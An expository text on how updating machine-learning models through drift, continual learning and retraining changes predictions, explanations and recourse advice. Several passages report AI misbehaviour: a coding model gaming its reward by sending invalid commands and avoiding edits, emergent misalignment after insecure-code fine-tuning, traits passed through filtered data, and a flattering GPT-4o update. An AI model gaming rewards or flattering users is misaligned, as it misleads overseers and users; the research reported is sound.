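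Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people, and Crooked Timber (2026) observes that human minds are often opaque to each other and sometimes to themselves. An engineer could print every step of a network's computation, but that is a weak advantage if nobody can understand the printout. Being able to rerun the network on Eric's record with only the eyebrows changed matters more. Nobody can do that with Mary, because she remembers him. But Eric may have no access to the network, in which case he might learn more by questioning Mary.

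Zerilli puts humans in the same category as deep networks. We accept explanations from judges and officials in terms of what they believed and wanted, although nobody can trace those beliefs and desires back to neurons. Zerilli concludes that similar explanations may often be enough to assess an automated decision, provided they also match how the system behaves. If Mary says that she diagnosed apnoea because Eric breathes shallowly at night, her explanation has the right form. But it doesn't match her behaviour if she would make the same diagnosis for a patient with bushy eyebrows who sleeps well.

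## How new data changes a model, and why the result is hard to foresee

A hospital may want its model to keep learning from every patient, as a doctor like Mary does. The usual reason is data drift, in which patients no longer resemble those in the training records or the same findings no longer indicate the same illness.

### Three ways the data can drift

Let X be the inputs, such as a patient's findings, and Y the correct answer, such as whether that patient has pneumonia. P(X) describes how often each combination of findings occurs, P(Y) describes how common pneumonia is, and P(Y|X) describes how likely pneumonia is for a patient with given findings. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) classify drift by which of these distributions changes.

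In covariate drift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) doesn't. If a retirement home opens near the hospital, the average patient gets older, but a 60-year-old with a given temperature and oxygen reading is as likely to have pneumonia as before. A model with the right formula can keep it. (It may have seen too few 90-year-olds in training to have the formula right for them.)

In label shift, P(Y) changes. Suppose a bad winter raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 10% to 20%, and one set of findings is four times as common among patients with pneumonia as among the rest. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a patient with these findings has pneumonia rises from 31% to 50%. So P(Y|X) changes too, even though pneumonia produces the same findings as before.

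Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. In the clearest cases, the relationship between inputs and outcome has itself changed. For example, a new strain of a pathogen might cause pneumonia without lowering the patient's oxygen. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example for language models, the question of which team Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami as the answer.

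Covariate drift is the easiest kind to detect, because it shows up before anyone knows the correct answers, but it is a poor guide to whether a model needs updating. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined a public dataset of 590,000 transactions used for fraud detection. Between its earlier and later halves, 190 of the 428 inputs had clearly shifted, yet the model didn't become consistently less accurate. A broken sensor can also look like drift, and Sadeghian and colleagues warn that a model retrained on its readings learns the fault.

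Sometimes it isn't clear what concept drift would mean. If the hospital had never treated anyone over 100 until this year, there is no earlier P(Y|X) for those patients to compare with this year's. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift fails in this situation, and proposes a replacement that researchers can estimate from samples.

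### Occasional, monitored and continuous updating

Hatherley describes three ways of keeping a model up to date. Under conventional updating, someone, perhaps a user or an auditor, notices a problem, and the developer gathers data and issues a new version. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring, but each update is still a separate operation. Under continuous updating, new data routinely flow back into the model to improve it as well as repair it.

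*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a factory system that is close to the monitored kind. Once a week, for each facility, a program checks whether performance has fallen past a threshold, whether staff have replaced or serviced equipment, and whether enough new data have accumulated. If the checks trigger retraining, the system tests several candidate models on past data and the best one advances. The new model may have a different architecture from its predecessor, so an update can replace the whole formula as well as its multipliers.

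Dasari's experiments suggest that retraining a model on a fixed schedule can work better than monitoring it to decide when to retrain. They compared retraining at regular intervals with retraining when errors crossed a threshold or a statistical test detected drift. Each policy had a limit of 5 to 20 retrainings per data stream, and the old model stayed in use while the new one trained. For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, the regular schedule beat both monitoring methods when the drift was abrupt or gradual. The threshold method used much of its retraining allowance on noise before any drift occurred, and the statistical test tended to miss gradual drift. The monitoring methods did better than the schedule only when the data kept switching back and forth between two patterns.

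The choice of retraining policy stopped mattering when the model also made a small update after every case. In 54 comparisons, no policy beat skipping full retraining by a practically significant margin. These were simple linear models that were given the correct answer immediately, whereas a hospital may wait days for a confirmed diagnosis and a lender may wait years to find out whether a customer repays.

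### One update, step by step

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.8. Both weights are 0.5. A record now arrives for a past customer with inputs (1,1) who failed to repay, so the target is 0. The rule for the update is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the list of slopes that backpropagation computes, and the learning rate is the step size. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope for each weight is the error times the input. The model predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for this customer instead of 0, so the error is 1 and both slopes are 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, each weight becomes 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.3.

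Before the update, an applicant with inputs (0,2) would have scored 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and the lender would have approved the loan. After it, the same applicant, with nothing in their file changed, scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the lender refuses. The refusal is due to somebody else's unpaid loan, which a list of the applicant's own inputs can't show.

For this model, we can work out exactly how the update affects anyone:

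change in score = −learning rate × error × (x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)

Here *x* is the applicant and *x*′ is the record used for the update. For (0,2) this gives −0.2 × 1 × 2 = −0.4. For an applicant with inputs (1,−1) it gives zero, because the two effects cancel. In a deep network, the neural tangent kernel replaces the sum in brackets, but the result is only an approximation, which gets worse as steps accumulate. The kernel also depends on every weight in the network, so nobody can tell by looking at two files whether one will affect the other.

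### Forgetting

Suppose the lender keeps training on only the (1,1) record. Each step multiplies both weights by 0.6, so after ten steps they are about 0.003 and an applicant with inputs (0,2) scores 0.006. If an earlier customer with those inputs had repaid in full, the original model's score of 1.0 was correct and the updated model's score is almost completely wrong. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

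Weights of −0.5 and 0.5 would fit both cases, giving 0 for (1,1) and 1 for (0,2), but training on the new record alone doesn't lead to them. If the lender alternates between the two records, the weights do settle there. Mixing old cases into the new training data in this way is called replay. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) tested replay after a simulated change in vehicle data, using the F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. The score on new data rose from 0.52 to about 0.65. The score on old data also rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.69, whereas forgetting would have lowered it.

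Replay requires the developer to have kept the old data and to know which parts still matter. This is harder for language models. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. After training on the twentieth fact, the model answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly if each fact had been taught by repeating one statement in two formats, and 46% if each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

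A follow-up experiment chose the training method for the original fact independently of the method for ten later facts. The model answered 8 to 9% of questions about the original fact when training on the later facts was repetitive, and 44 to 48% when it was varied. The training method for the original fact made no clear difference. So nobody can tell from an update alone how long its effects will last, because that depends on later updates.

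The models retained traces of the forgotten facts. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact but still assigned the statement of that fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. A median of 69% of the original increase in log probability remained. A developer who relies on questions to test a model could therefore conclude that an update had erased a fact that still affects the model's probabilities.

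Smaller updates seem to reduce forgetting, but they can also limit learning. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of small language models that learn from user feedback, notes that training a compact set of added weights causes less forgetting than adjusting all of the model's weights, but also less learning. O'Neill and colleagues already used such added weights in their main experiment. They also tried to make successive updates interfere less with each other by forcing them to use separate directions. The overlap fell by more than half, but accuracy on earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

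### When a model shapes its own training data

The lender in the example has refused the applicant with inputs (0,2), so it will never find out whether this person would have repaid. Repayments by customers it still approves may raise the second weight again, but the lender will never see the most direct evidence that the refusal was wrong, which is repayment by people with inputs like (0,2). The effect of one unlucky update can therefore last a long time, and the lender's loss figures will look fine because they include only approved customers.

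Recommenders influence their data more directly. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) point out in *Position* that a system that keeps suggesting one kind of content can change what its users like, and their new preferences then become its training data. Matching a driver with a passenger also changes which matches a ride-hailing company can make next, because the driver ends up somewhere else.

Feedback can also reward behaviour that nobody wanted. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases at Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning on live use, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards based on users' reactions. At first, the developers discarded examples in which Composer had sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to send invalid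 commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided the penalty for failing. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward function never penalised it for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed the share of edits falling and changed the reward function.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than simulations do, because people trying to get work done will complain. This seems right for broken commands, but it is less reassuring about behaviour users enjoy, such as flattery.

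### Copies that drift apart

Hatherley calls changes in one model over time "diachronic evolution" and differences between copies of a model "synchronic variation". Training on the same data in a different order is enough to make two hospitals' copies diverge.

Suppose the lender has two branches that both start with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Both receive the same two records, (1,1) with a target of 0 and (0,2) with a target of 1.

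| | First record | Weights | Second record | Weights | Score for (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | (1,1) | 0.3, 0.3 | (0,2) | 0.3, 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Branch 2 | (0,2) | 0.5, 0.5 | (1,1) | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 |

Branch 2's model already scored (0,2) correctly when that record came in, so the record didn't change the model. A new applicant with inputs (0,2) now gets a loan at Branch 1 and a refusal at Branch 2.

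If both branches trained on the two records many times, they would converge on the same weights, −0.5 and 0.5. The loss for this linear model and these two records has a single lowest point, so the order of the records affects only the path the weights take to reach it. Deep networks can have many equally good sets of weights, like those of Networks A and B, and which set a developer gets can depend on chance.

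### Which systems learn while in use

Some companies run models that learn continuously. In 2021 Lyft deployed a matching algorithm that updated itself from live results. According to Behdin and colleagues, it was the first documented system of its kind in ride-hailing and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft's researchers said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and tested it at length before the global launch. In fraud detection and other streaming applications, models are usually retrained on a schedule, according to Dasari.

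Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day and changes several times daily. Its training method needs data from the version being adjusted, so each update makes users' reactions to earlier versions less useful. Cursor reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Behdin and colleagues report that this approach led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer, which handles longer tasks, gets a new version as often as every five hours.

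Most language model providers train on a fixed dataset and release a new model every few months. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) observes that a typical model gains nothing from the conversations it has between releases. One reason is that feedback in words is hard to learn from. If a user replies "too long" to a draft email, the complaint might apply to every answer, to all emails, or only to that one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a single message may imply several changes for different situations, or may not justify any.

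Another reason is that changing the weights invalidates earlier checks. A released model's test results, safety reviews and any outside approval all apply to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing this certification is a bigger drawback than the computation needed for updating.

Developers can avoid this problem by leaving the weights alone and changing what the model reads. A chatbot may store notes about a user and add them to later questions. *SEEK* (2026) compared the two approaches for a language model that evaluates search results. After three rounds of feedback, updating the weights raised the model's main F1 score from 0.781 to 0.796. Updating only an external collection of written skills raised it to 0.792, about three quarters of the gain. The weights stay fixed in the second approach, but a user who can't see the added text will still see the answers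 change.

### What accuracy figures leave out

How predictable an update is depends on what is being predicted. The average accuracy of a medical model's next version may be easy to estimate even when that version's answer for a particular patient is hard to predict.

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual patients. Suppose each is wrong about 10% of patients. They never disagree if they make the same mistakes, but they disagree about 20% of patients if their mistakes don't overlap.

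A better model can also introduce new errors. Say the old version is wrong about 100 patients in 1,000 and the update about 80. It may have corrected 20 mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have corrected all 100 and made 80 new ones, in which case 180 patients get a different diagnosis. The improvement is two percentage points either way. (A compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one keeps, would tell these two cases apart.)

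Hatherley cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that adding training data can sometimes lower a model's overall accuracy or make it worse for the group it already served worst. In industrial inspection, *InCLAD* (2026) finds that the performance of models that keep learning depends on how the sequence of tasks is structured, as well as on the detector's design.

*Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026), a study of heating demand in Munich, shows that retraining can improve some models and make others worse. Over four years, the researchers retrained eight forecasting models whenever a test detected drift. The typical error of one tree-based model fell from 30% of average demand to 19%, and another's fell from 26% to 19%, but two of the other models got worse. The benefit in a given year was not consistently related to how much drift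 the researchers had measured. Knowing how much the data had drifted would therefore not have been enough to predict which models would gain from retraining.

Practitioners expect some updates to make a model worse, and Sadeghian and colleagues describe going back to the previous version as routine. They tested a policy that first tries out each retrained model on a small scale. When one retraining was weighted no more heavily than a single prediction error, skipping this trial gave better overall results on 11 of 13 data streams. Most of the retrained models were probably good enough to use at once, so the trial mainly delayed improvements. A lender can average losses from a bad update over thousands of customers, but a hospital may have good reason to accept the delay.

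### Narrow training with broad effects

All these examples concern the task the developer was trying to improve. More surprisingly, training on one task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They expected it to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time on similar requests. But it also began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans and illegal or violent advice. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call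 this emergent misalignment.

In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Since the insecure code was the same with or without the request, the researchers suspect that the apparent intention behind it matters. A developer who checked only the code in the training data could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

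Even careful filtering of training data may not stop a model from picking up unwanted behaviour. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code. They then had it generate sequences of numbers and removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

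Stopping the training early doesn't solve the problem. Betley and colleagues checked an open model every 10 training steps and found that the versions trained on secure and insecure code began to answer differently after about 40 steps. The version trained on insecure code then grew steadily more likely to give harmful answers while it was still improving at the coding task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews six studies of this effect, three of which describe a sudden onset. The studies may differ partly because of what they measure, since the probability of a harmful answer can rise smoothly for some time before the answers visibly change. If the onset is sudden in some models, a good test result halfway through training is weak evidence of how the model will behave at the end.

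Emergent misalignment is better understood than when Betley and colleagues first reported it in February 2025. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other data. It tends to be stronger when a question resembles the training data in format, so a model trained on code shows more of it when asked to answer in code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. The effect is therefore partly predictable, but only for someone who already suspects it and has chosen suitable questions.

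### Two disputed updates to GPT-4

Public arguments about changing models have often confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and many readers concluded that the model had got much worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither seemed able to do the task. The study had also counted working code as unusable because the June version put formatting marks around it. The change in behaviour was real and could break a program that depended on the old format, but the prime-number test didn't show a loss of mathematical ability.

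The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a clearer failure. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its standard tests and trials with users also looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI missed the problem partly because none of the tests that decided the release specifically measured flattery.

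### What developers can forecast

Average loss is the easiest thing to predict. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used smaller models, trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to predict its final loss on a set of code. For a model already in use, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* derives an upper limit on average error after drift from estimates of how much the inputs, P(X), and the relationship between inputs and outputs, P(Y|X), have changed. But a limit on the average doesn't show which people will get wrong answers.

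Developers can also measure many of an update's effects before releasing it. If they run the old and new versions on 1,000 past cases and 50 answers change, the share that would change across similar cases is probably between 3.5% and 6.5%, and they can examine each of the 50. Composer's five-hour cycle includes automated tests for this reason, though Jackson and colleagues accept that a new version may be worse in unexpected ways. Such tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include, so a company that trained a model to write code and tested it only on code would miss the answers about enslaving humans.

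For simple online learners, mathematicians can guarantee something before any data arrive. Suppose the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, as it is for the lender's model. A standard result, which goes back to Martin Zinkevich in 2003, then holds for a suitably chosen learning rate:

total loss − total loss of the best fixed weights ≤ D × G × √T

*T* is the number of cases, *D* is the distance from the starting weights to the best fixed weights, and *G* is the gradient's maximum length. If *D* and *G* are both 1, then over 10,000 cases the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most 100, or an average of 0.01 per case. This holds for any order of cases, even if someone picks them to mislead the model.

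The guarantee is weaker under concept drift, because there may be no fixed weights that do well if the right answers change halfway through. No comparable guarantee covers deep networks in general, since their loss isn't convex. Even for the lender, the limit applies only to the total over all customers, so one applicant's score can still fall from 1.0 to 0.6 overnight.

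## What an update does to feature rankings and advice

When an update lowers an applicant's score from 1.0 to 0.6, the explanation the lender gave the day before may no longer fit the model, or it may still be mostly right. We can find out by testing it on the new model.

### A test for stale explanations

Suppose an explanation of version 1 lists the most important inputs for a case. To test whether the list still applies to version 2, we can replace those inputs with typical values, run version 2 on the altered case and measure how far the output moves. The result means little unless we repeat the test with the inputs listed by a new explanation of version 2, to see how well an up-to-date list does, and with randomly chosen inputs, to see how well a list does by chance.

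When retraining lowered the oxygen multiplier in the pneumonia formula, the 60-year-old's attributions for temperature, oxygen and age went from 2, 3 and 1 to 2, 1.8 and 1. Oxygen ranks first in the old explanation, and replacing the patient's oxygen reading with the reference patient's 98 lowers the updated score by 1.8. Temperature ranks first in a fresh explanation, and replacing it lowers the score by 2. Replacing an input chosen at random lowers the score by 1.6 on average. Following the old explanation therefore achieves 90% of the reduction from following the fresh one, only slightly more than the 80% achieved by choosing at random.

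A simpler method is to compare the two rankings directly. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026), which tracks how a model's explanations shift during training, defines the drift for one input as

drift = 1 − ρ

where ρ is the rank correlation between the old and new attributions. For the pneumonia patient, two of the three inputs have swapped places, so ρ is 0.5 and the drift is 0.5. That looks far worse than a loss of 10%, because a ranking ignores how close the top two inputs are. The opposite error is also possible. When the lender's two weights both fell from 0.5 to 0.3, every attribution shrank by 40%, but no ranking changed and the drift was zero.

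*Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes subtracting the old attributions from the new ones. For the pneumonia patient this gives 0, −1.2 and 0, which correctly traces the whole change to oxygen.

### Old explanations of fraud alerts

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) ran the full test on about 590,000 transactions sorted by date. The earliest 60% were the training data, and the rest formed four windows of 59,054 transactions each. In every window, more than half of the 376 inputs had clearly shifted since the training period, but Ozechi detected no change in how the inputs related to fraud.

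The detector was an isolation forest, which flags unusual transactions without using fraud labels. Each of its trees splits the data on randomly chosen inputs until the transactions are separated. Unusual transactions tend to be isolated after fewer splits, so fewer splits give a higher anomaly score. The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a transaction down each tree and credits the input used at each split. The credit is the number of training transactions before the split divided by the number left on this transaction's side. For example, a split that reduces a group of 1,000 to 10 gives its input a credit of 100.

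Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked inputs with their median values from the training period and measured the relative change in the current model's score:

| Window | Fresh explanation | Old explanation | Random inputs | Old as a share of fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.19% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.19% | 72% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.19% | 77% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.21% | 72% |

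The old explanations kept 72 to 77% of the fidelity of fresh ones and scored about 14 to 16 times as high as the random control. They got no worse from window to window.

The gap appears at the first update and then stays the same size, which is odd. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, so two forests built from identical data would give somewhat different explanations. Part of the gap may therefore come from rebuilding the forest rather than from the new data. Retraining on the same data with different random choices would show how large that part is. The paper is inconsistent about whether each new forest learned from one window or from all the data up to that point. If it was all the data, at least 60% of the training records never changed, which would have helped the old explanations stay accurate.

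Ozechi also used one frozen forest to explain the transactions in all four windows. Replacing the top five inputs changed the forest's score by 3.49% in the first window and 3.17% in the last, a relative drop of 9.1%, so the explanations of later transactions accounted for less of the score. This is probably partly because importance had spread over more inputs, since the top five's share of total importance fell from 18% to 17%. Freezing a model keeps its existing explanations true, but it doesn't guarantee that new ones will be as good.

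This result comes from one dataset, one explanation method and one detector, an isolation forest, which is not a neural network. Even the fresh explanations moved the score by only about 4%, so a list of five inputs out of 376 seems to leave most of the score unexplained.

### Rankings from retrained networks

For neural networks, the best evidence compares the old and new models' feature rankings but doesn't test the old rankings on the new model. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) trained networks with five layers of 50 units, then retrained them from the same starting weights on slightly different data. For loan applications, they added random noise to the training records. For national life expectancy, they trained first on data from before 2012 and then on the full dataset.

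The table compares four attribution methods by how many of a case's top three inputs stayed in the top three after retraining and still counted in the same direction. The input gradient gives the multipliers that hold exactly at one applicant's inputs. LIME fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs for similar applicants. SHAP averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many slightly altered copies of the applicant.

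| Method | Loans: average share kept | Loans: cases with all three kept | Life expectancy: average share kept | Life expectancy: cases with all three kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 51% | 7% | 63% | 18% |
| LIME | 63% | 18% | 69% | 27% |
| SHAP | 64% | 19% | 58% | 13% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% | 94% | 91% |

The input gradient's poor result is unsurprising, since its multipliers can change as soon as one hidden unit switches on or off. SmoothGrad's good result isn't enough reason to choose it, because a stable explanation isn't necessarily a faithful one. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) scores stability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation. A method that attributed every refusal to income, under every model, would get a perfect score of 1. SmoothGrad is much better than that, but averaging over an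 applicant's neighbours must blur some of what is specific to the applicant. We would need to test the old SmoothGrad rankings on the new networks to know how meaningful its 94% is.

Developers can also make rankings more stable through the way they train. Weight decay adds a penalty of γ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, which keeps the parameters small. Meyer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

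distance between old and new parameters ≤ √(L × D / γ) + C

Here *D* is the distance between the two datasets, *L* measures how sensitive the first model is to small changes in its inputs, and *C* is a small constant. Quadrupling the weight decay halves the first term. The proof assumes that training has a single best solution, which deep networks generally lack, but weight decay also helped in the experiments. On the life-expectancy data, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 cut the average change in the gradients from 0.295 to 0.003. Some of this drop is automatic, because smaller weights tend to produce smaller gradients, but agreement between the two models' top five inputs also improved. Replacing *r* with a smoother function helped too.

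An industrial case is more encouraging. Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, studied a network that predicts a pressure difference in a coal-fired power plant from eight measurements. They trained it on data from January, and by 7 to 10 April its errors had crossed the limit for an update. They updated it in three ways, and the overall order of importance stayed nearly the same each time. One air temperature briefly gained importance while new data were scarce, then fell back. However, an overall ranking averages over many cases, so it can stay the same even when the rankings for individual cases change.

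Image classifiers can also change which part of a picture they rely on. *Remembering for the Right Reasons* (2020) studies networks as they learn a series of tasks. Their saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, drifted away from the original evidence for the first task, even though training replayed old examples. Penalizing departures from the earlier maps reduced this drift.

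### Updating a ranking as the model learns

If a model learns from every new case, recomputing its feature ranking from scratch each time soon becomes too expensive. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) spreads the work over the stream of data. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when someone swaps one input's values between cases. For each new case, iPFI swaps in a value from an earlier one, measures the rise in error and adjusts a running average:

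new importance = (1 − α) × old importance + α × rise in error

In one experiment, a forest of decision trees learned from a stream of artificial data. After 10,000 cases, the researchers swapped two important inputs, education and age, with two unimportant ones, car and salary. As the model adapted, the importance estimates changed to reflect the swap.

The running average adjusts slowly after an update. With α = 0.001, cases from before the update still carry 37% of the weight after 1,000 new cases. A larger α speeds up the adjustment but makes the estimates noisier. So the ranking is least reliable just after an update, when people are most likely to look at it.

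*iSAGE* (2023) applies a similar idea to SAGE, a method that divides a model's predictive performance among its inputs by trying them in many combinations. Ordinary SAGE gives wrong scores if the model or the data change during the calculation.

Another way to save computation is to run the slower method only when it seems necessary. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) calculates SHAP values when a test detects drift between two batches of training data, and otherwise uses the trees' faster built-in measure. This could miss updates that happen without drift, such as the lender's.

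iPFI and iSAGE rank inputs for the model as a whole, so they can't tell one applicant why a score fell. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026) mentions a method called DeltaSHAP that comes closer, since it attributes changes in a prediction over time, for example while a hospital monitors a patient.

### Advice that stops working

Counterfactual explanations are more vulnerable to updates because people act on them, which takes time. Before the update, an applicant with inputs (0,1) scored 0.5, below the lender's threshold of 0.8. The lender refused the loan and advised raising the second input to 1.6, which would score exactly 0.8. While the applicant worked on this, the update lowered both weights to 0.3. Raising the second input to 1.6 now gives a score of only 0.48, and the applicant would need 2.67 to reach the threshold. A feature ranking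 would not have changed, since the second input accounts for the applicant's whole score under both versions.

Researchers call this kind of advice recourse. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) credits Ferrario and Loi with naming the failure an "unfortunate counterfactual event".

The usual aim of finding the smallest sufficient change makes the problem worse, because it leaves the applicant only just over the threshold. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, show that cheaper advice is more likely to fail after an update. For a linear model whose boundary moves a distance δ against the applicants without turning, they derive

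probability of failure = 1 − exp(−δ/m)

where *m* is the average distance by which the advice clears the old boundary. (They assume that these distances follow an exponential distribution.) If the boundary moves by half of *m*, 39% of the advice fails.

In each experiment, they generated advice from a model trained on older data, retrained the same kind of model on newer data, and counted how much of the advice the new model rejected. The share ranged from 0 to 100%. With bail records from 1978 and 1980, retraining a linear model invalidated 97 to 98% of the advice, even though the model's accuracy only changed from 94% to 95%. For a network with three small hidden layers, the share was 19% or 91%, depending on how the researchers generated the advice. For a network with five, it was almost zero.

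But 30% of the larger network's advice failed when the researchers moved from school records in Jordan to records in Kuwait. Each dataset had fewer than 130 pupils, so the exact percentage means little. Still, the results give no reason to think that accuracy or depth reliably protects people who follow the advice.

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model uses activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to predict skill, because good programmers are often active there. The company therefore advises rejected applicants to post there more often, and many of them use a tool that posts automatically. GitHub activity then stops predicting skill, and the retrained model no longer uses it. Advice to take a master's degree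 would be more likely to keep working, because studying can make someone a better programmer.

In a simulation based on real college grades, the acceptance rate among people who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. It didn't fall for people whose advice targeted a cause of good grades. König and colleagues deliberately made the input that doesn't cause good grades easier to change, so the 80% drop shows how large the effect can be, not its usual size. They also construct a case in which advice that targets causes fails.

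### Advice with a safety margin

A lender can allow for an update in advance by asking for more than the current model requires. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for the advice *x*″ that minimises

(worst loss over all allowed changes δ to the weights) + λ × (cost of moving from *x* to *x*″)

The loss is high when the changed model would still refuse the applicant, and λ sets how much the applicant's effort counts. The algorithm finds the change in the weights that raises the loss most for the current advice, then adjusts the advice to reduce both the loss and the effort. It repeats these two steps until the result converges.

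If each of the two-weight lender's weights could fall by up to 0.1, the weight on the second figure could be as low as 0.4, and the applicant would have to raise that figure to 0.8/0.4 = 2. The actual update lowered the weights by 0.2, so an applicant who reached 2 would score 0.6 and still be refused. Allowing for a fall of 0.2 gives the correct target, 2.67. But the applicant then has to raise the figure by 1.67 instead of 0.6, and if the update never comes, most of that increase is unnecessary.

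Upadhyay and colleagues report robustness of 67 to 100% on lending and education data, without making the advised changes much harder for applicants. When the model is nonlinear, their algorithm approximates it linearly near the applicant, so the safety margin depends on how accurate that approximation is.

### Repairing advice after every update

A margin that covers one update may not cover twenty. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, instead revise existing advice as the model changes. Their program stores each person's original inputs, the current advice and the outcome the person wants. At regular intervals it does the following:

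1. If the current model would now give the desired outcome for the original inputs, it retires the advice.
2. If the current model rejects the advice, or gives the desired outcome a probability below 0.6, it repairs the advice.
3. Otherwise it usually leaves the advice alone.

Each repair is a small step in the direction

2û + r̂

Here the unit vector r̂ points back towards the person's original inputs, which stops the advice from becoming needlessly demanding. The unit vector û points towards approval, and the researchers tried two ways of finding it. The first method queries the model at random points near the current advice and estimates which direction raises the probability of approval fastest. The second moves the advice towards nearby recent cases that had the desired outcome and that the model classifies correctly.

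The researchers tested this on three artificial data streams with gradual drift, using a linear model and a decision tree that both learned as data arrived. The original advice came from a method designed to withstand model changes. After 2,000 new cases, the results were:

| Stream | Original advice still valid | Repaired advice valid |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane | 29% (linear), 35% (tree) | 97–100% |
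| Sine | 75% (linear), 71% (tree) | 95–100% |
| SEA | 100% (linear), 99% (tree) | 100% |

With the tree, 200 rounds of repairs took under 3 seconds, while regenerating the robust advice once took 7 to 8 seconds. A much simpler method, which picks the nearest case that the model would approve, took about 0.05 seconds for eight rounds. Its advice was always valid at the end and required smaller changes, but the repaired advice was usually more realistic, meaning closer to recent cases with the desired outcome. So far the evidence comes only from artificial streams with few inputs.

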